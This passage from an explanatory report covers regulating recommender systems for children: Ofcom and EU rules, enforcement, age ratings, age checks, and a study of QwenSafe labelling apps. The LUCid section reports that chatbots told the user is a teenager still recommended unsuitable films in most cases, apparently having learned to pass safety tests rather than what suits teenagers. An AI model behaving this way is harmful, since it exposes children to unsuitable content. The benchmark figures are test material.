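| Ofcom: exclude priority content or give it low prominence | Mask, or a penalty on the score |
| Ofcom: act on a child's negative feedback | Mask for that video, penalty for similar ones |
| Commission: prevent risky recommendations, especially repeated ones | Mask, or a cap on repeated exposure |
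| Commission: prefer explicit signals to watch time | A change to the reward |
| Both: assess the risks to children | None on any single recommendation |

The Commission also asks platforms to let minors reset their recommendations completely and permanently. This is easy in BCTS, because the service can delete the child's reward estimates and keep the permission scores. If a service had blended the two into a single score, a reset would also erase what it had learned from the parent. The Commission wants platforms to explain why they recommended each item, and the feature lists in IBM's patent application could help with this. It also wants them to avoid collecting so much behavioural data that a minor feels constantly watched. Collecting less would leave a contextual bandit with less context to learn from.

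Both regulators had in mind services that carry users' uploads, such as TikTok and YouTube. A service that streams only licensed films would mostly fall outside these two texts and under older rules for broadcasters and video on demand. The IBM film recommender was a system of this second type.

### Investigations and fines

The fines Ofcom has publicised so far concern access to harmful sites more than what a recommender shows. In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to respond to a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). Since October 2025 it has fined 11 providers more than £7 million in total, according to LBC's *Ofcom opens investigation into Meta over potential failure to comply*. The total includes the £520,000 it fined the message board 4chan, mostly for not protecting children from pornography. The maximum fine is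 £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

On 16 July 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether TikTok, which runs a large recommender, was failing in its duty to keep harmful content away from children, including by using inadequate age checks. Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *UK regulator investigates TikTok over child safety concerns*, reports that gathering and analysing the evidence would take at least three months. TikTok replied that it strictly enforces age-appropriate experiences and is confident that it meets its obligations.

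The other investigation concerns risk assessment. According to the UK government's *Online Safety Act* memorandum, services did not have to assess whether children used them, or what risks those children faced, before the children's codes. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) opened in October. LBC reports that it concerns whether Meta properly assessed the risks of Instants, an Instagram feature for sharing content that disappears after viewing, before launching it in May. Meta says it carried out a risk analysis and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch. Because the duty is to assess risk before a launch, Ofcom could find a breach without showing that any child saw anything harmful.

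### Whether children notice a difference

Ofcom surveyed children aged 11 to 17 in March and April 2025, before the new duties took effect, and again that November and December. Quinn reports the results in *TikTok and YouTube ‘not making websites safer for children’*. In both surveys, about seven in ten children said they had encountered harmful content. Personalised feeds were the most common route to it, at 37% before the duties and 35% after. The share of children whom a service had asked to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%.

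These figures suggest that age checks spread faster than feeds improved, but they measure the feeds only roughly. A child who saw 20 harmful videos a month before the duties and two a month afterwards would report having seen harmful content in both surveys. Children also differ in what they call harmful, and the second survey came only a few months after the rules took effect. Tests with simulated accounts, such as those of YouTube's eating disorder recommendations described earlier, count the videos directly, but a researcher's script may not behave like a real teenager.

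Ofcom drew a firmer conclusion than the survey alone would support. It had asked TikTok and YouTube to explain by the end of April 2026 how they would make children's feeds safer, and it said neither had committed to significant changes. Both companies said their feeds were already safe for children.

Neither side estimated how much stricter feeds would reduce viewing. A platform could find out by giving a random half of its teenage accounts a stricter mask and comparing how long the two groups watch. YouTube's engineers already run such experiments on secondary measures, as the *ACT* test showed. Total watch time would be a crude measure, though, because it would not show whether every teenager lost a little or a few lost nearly everything they liked.

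### Ratings, genres and Apple's age tiers

The IBM researchers wrote their rule in terms of genre, which is a poor substitute for an official age rating because it describes the kind of story rather than how strong the material is. *Sausage Party* (2016) is an animated comedy rated R in the United States, so a rule that let children watch all animation would allow it. *Goosebumps* (2015) is rated PG but is usually classed as horror as well as comedy, so a ban on horror would remove it from a nine-year-old's list.

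Ratings boards give a single rating to the whole film, so a parent who minds cruelty but not swearing can't tell from an R alone whether the film got it for cruelty or swearing. The boards review films one at a time before release, which would be impossible for the videos that users upload to a large platform every day. Platforms therefore depend on labels from the supplier or from software.

Apple's App Store has its own rating rule, which *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) describes. Developers submitting an app fill in a questionnaire about violence, sexual content, gambling and other sensitive material, and their answers lead to an age rating. Until 2025, the tiers were 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+, and an app with even mild cartoon violence, mild crude humour or mildly frightening content had to be 9+ or higher. Apple has since replaced the top two tiers with 13+, 16+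 and 18+.

Apple requires a child account for users under 13 and offers one to anyone under 18. A parent can let developers see the child's age range without revealing the date of birth. The developer's answers affect the app's rating, so if the developer leaves something out, the parent's settings will rely on the wrong rating.

An app rating also gives little information about individual items inside the app. In the Australian stores the researchers examined, Apple and Google both rated Netflix 12+. That rating may help a parent decide whether to install the app, but a recommender inside Netflix needs a label for every film.

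The two stores can rate the same product differently. *The Sims FreePlay*, a game with identical screenshots in both, had an R18+ rating on Google Play and 15+ on the App Store. Google's reasons were simulated gambling and in-game purchases, while Apple's included sexual content, nudity, alcohol and tobacco. A rule that forbids apps rated above a teenager's age could therefore block the game on an Android phone and allow it on an iPhone in the same household.

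### How well software can check a label

Denipitiyage and colleagues built QwenSafe to check developers' answers automatically. It is a vision-language model, a program that takes in both images and text. It uses an app's screenshots and description to predict which of Apple's 12 content descriptors apply. The researchers started with an open model with about eight billion parameters, trained it on 79,500 questions and answers about 2,340 popular apps, and then trained it further on examples of its own mistakes.

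The model was tested on 981 other apps, with the developers' declarations taken as correct. The main measure was recall, the share of declared descriptors that the model found.

| Descriptor | Qwen3-VL (starting model) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QwenSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror or fear | 26% | 49% | 40% |
| Realistic violence | 26% | 52% | 60% |
| Sexual content or nudity | 28% | 43% | 51% |
| Profanity or crude humour | 10% | 41% | 46% |
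| Alcohol, tobacco or drugs | 14% | 43% | 54% |
| Average over all 12 | 24% | 50% | 51% |

QwenSafe's average recall was more than double that of its starting model, but it still missed about half of what developers had declared. It led Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, by only one percentage point, and Gemini was better at finding horror. Newer general-purpose models may well do better than either.

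The second measure in the main comparison is what share of the apps the model cleared really lacked the descriptor. QwenSafe averaged 93%, but a model that cleared every app would also score well, because any given descriptor is absent from most apps. Both measures concern missed content, but a parent would also want to know how much harmless content the model blocks.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of QwenSafe's errors on horror. They fit only if 115 of the 981 apps had declared horror or fear themes, of which QwenSafe found 46 and missed 69. The second measure implies that it wrongly flagged at most about 30 of the other 866. A mask built on these labels would wrongly block few apps, but it would let through 60% of those that declared horror or fear themes. A service could lower the model's threshold to catch more of them, but it would also wrongly block more apps.

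The test may understate what software could do with films. A developer chooses what a game's screenshots and sales description show, so both may leave out a frightening scene in the last third of the game. A streaming service has the whole film, including its dialogue and subtitles, and could run the model on all of it.

Denipitiyage and colleagues also used QwenSafe to look for content that developers had failed to declare. It flagged 9.37% of the test apps, or about 92. Of these, 21 had a 4+ rating, which is meant for apps with no objectionable material. The count relies on the model's own verdicts, which are often wrong about how strong the content is. Only half of its "mild" labels and about a quarter of its "strong" ones matched the developers' answers. The flags are best treated as a list for a person to check.

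The two results also rest on conflicting assumptions, because the researchers treated the declarations as correct when they measured recall, then treated disagreement with them as a sign that developers had left something out. If many declarations are incomplete, some of the model's apparent false alarms were correct, and the accuracy figures are less certain than they look. People who had used the apps could settle this by independently labelling a sample, much as volunteers do for films on Does the Dog Die?

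### Declared, verified and estimated ages

The simplest way to learn a user's age is to ask, but the European Commission considers this inadequate because a declared age is neither robust nor accurate. Quinn reports that nine in ten British children aged 8 to 12 use services with a minimum age of 13. Some may use a parent's account, but many have presumably given a false date of birth. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will be listed as 18 at the age of 15, and will then get an adult's recommendations.

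A service can check a user's age against a passport or another official document. The check is accurate if the document belongs to the person using the account, but some users have no document and others do not want to hand one over. The Commission says a platform must never keep the data from an age check or use it for another purpose.

Estimating age from a face requires no document, but it produces mistakes near the age limit. An estimator that is right on average, with a standard deviation of three years in its errors, may judge a 17-year-old to be over 18. A service can set the cutoff for estimated age higher than 18, which lets fewer children through but turns away more young adults.

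| Estimated age required | 12-year-olds taken for adults | 16-year-olds taken for adults | 22-year-olds taken for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2% | 25% | 9% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 5% | 37% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 84% |

If the adult feed required an estimated age of at least 18, a quarter of 16-year-olds would get it. Requiring 25 would stop nearly all of them, but most 22-year-olds would then need another way to prove their age. A single error rate for "minors" therefore means little without the ages of the people tested, because the same estimator would do much better on a group of mostly 12-year-olds than on a group of mostly 16-year-olds.

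TikTok relies partly on a different method, age inference. Users first enter a date of birth, and the company then looks for signs that it is false. Eastern Eye's *TikTok under UK investigation over child safety and age check concerns* lists profile names, biographies, voices, facial features and viewing behaviour among the signs platforms use. A moderator reviews suspect accounts. TikTok says that a pilot in Europe removed thousands of underage accounts, according to Engadget's *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*. That figure doesn't show how many underage accounts the system missed, which is needed to work out its error rate.

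Ofcom's report on age assurance found that age inference may in some cases have failed to identify "a significant proportion of children", as Erkul Dayanc reports, but the phrase is not a measurement. The Straits Times' *Britain opens probe into TikTok’s child-safety measures* quotes Kate Davies, an Ofcom director, as saying of age inference that "it is not in our guidance as an effective method of age check". Ofcom's code exempts users from the child's filter only if a highly effective check has found them to be adults. If inference does not qualify, TikTok's recommender should also apply the filter to people whom TikTok has merely inferred to be adults.

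Ofcom also raised the problem that a platform has to observe a child for some time before it can infer the child's age. If it shows the adult feed in the meantime, the child is unprotected. The platform can avoid this by starting everyone on the child's feed, then relaxing the filter for users who prove to be adults.

Viewing history alone may also reveal little about age, since the minors and adults in MovieLens 1M had similar genre profiles on average. Teenagers with unusual tastes may be easy to identify, but those who watch the same films as adults will look like adults. These teenagers would also lose the most favourites under a content rule.

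Governments are starting to use age to limit access to whole services. Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and Britain intends to introduce a similar ban in 2027. Such a limit masks the entire catalogue for a child below that age. It needs no content labels, but enforcing it depends entirely on the age check.

### When an assistant has to remember a user's age

People now also ask chatbots what to watch. An assistant that keeps a record of past conversations may already have a clue to the user's age, such as a mention of "my grade" in a question about homework. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants use clues like this, with 1,936 requests whose right answer depends on something about the user, such as age, religion or health, that the request doesn't mention.

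In seventy-five of the requests, a teenager asked for films or television programmes. Another language model judged each answer and failed any that included an R-rated film without a strong justification, or anything with intense or mature subject matter. The table gives the share of answers that passed.

| Assistant | No information about the user | Given the revealing conversation | Told the user is a teenager |
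|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17% | 21% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19% | 49% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 60% | 29% |

Even with information that the user was a teenager, the assistants gave unsuitable answers between 45% and 77% of the time. Yet with the same information, they responded appropriately to between 91% and 100% of teenagers' requests for alcohol or explicit material. Okite and colleagues suggest that the assistants have learned to recognise the kinds of request found in safety tests, but have not learned in general what suits a teenager. Two of the four assistants did better with the conversation than with the plain statement of age, and the paper does not explain why.

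An answer failed if it included even one unsuitable film. If an assistant suggests five films and each has an 85% chance of being suitable, all five are suitable only 44% of the time. The assistants' individual suggestions were therefore probably better than they appear in the table. All four assistants are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current ones may do better.

An assistant first has to find the revealing conversation. Many systems search a user's history for text that resembles the new request, so a request for a film brings up old conversations about films and misses the one about homework. To test this, Okite and colleagues chose revealing conversations that resembled the request as little as possible. On requests that depended on age, location or religion, with a history of 200 conversations, the best system put the right one among its top five results only 3% of the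 time. Giving the assistants the whole history, shortened to 50 conversations, helped only a little. Across all kinds of request, they took the user's situation into account in 49% to 57% of answers, compared with 43% to 47% with no history.

A film service can avoid both failures by storing the child's age as a field in the account, so that no search is needed, and removing every R-rated title before the assistant makes its suggestions. The assistant may still make poor suggestions, but only from films that the rule allows.

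### How errors in age and labels combine

A perfect mask applies the rule flawlessly to the information it has. Suppose a service takes 10% of minors for adults, and 5% of the films that minors may not watch have labels that wrongly mark them as suitable. The mask blocks a restricted film only if both the age and the label are right. If the two errors are independent, and a minor whom the service takes for an adult faces no restrictions, the share of restricted films that gets through is

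$$1 - (1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.05) = 0.145$$

or 14.5%. This is an average over all pairs of a minor and a restricted film, and no individual child experiences it. With 100 minors and 300 restricted films, ten of the minors can see all 300. Each of the other 90 can see 15.

As with a learned mask, the share of recommendations that break the rule could be much higher or lower than 14.5%, depending on whether the child likes the restricted films that get through. If a correctly identified teenager has ten favourites among the restricted films, the chance that at least one has the wrong label is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A child who prefers cartoons may never be recommended any of the 15 mislabelled films.

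The errors may also be more common among the children who most want restricted films. Suppose a fifth of minors love such films, and the service, which infers age from viewing, mistakes 30% of them and 5% of other minors for adults. The overall error rate is still 10%, but for the minors who love restricted films, the share that gets through is $1 - 0.70 \times 0.95$, or 33.5%.

With the original figures, better age checks would help more than better labels. Halving the age error to 5% reduces the share that gets through from 14.5% to 9.75%, while halving the label error reduces it only to 12.25%. Better labels would help more if the labels came from software alone. If a film service's software were no better at detecting horror in films than QwenSafe was in apps, it would mislabel 60% of horror films, and 64% would get through. Perfect age checks would lower that only to 60%.

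When a parent sets up an account, the parent supplies the child's age, so the first error disappears and 5% of restricted films get through. This protection applies only while the child uses that account. If the child opens another one with a false date of birth, the new account has neither the parent's rule nor the correct age.
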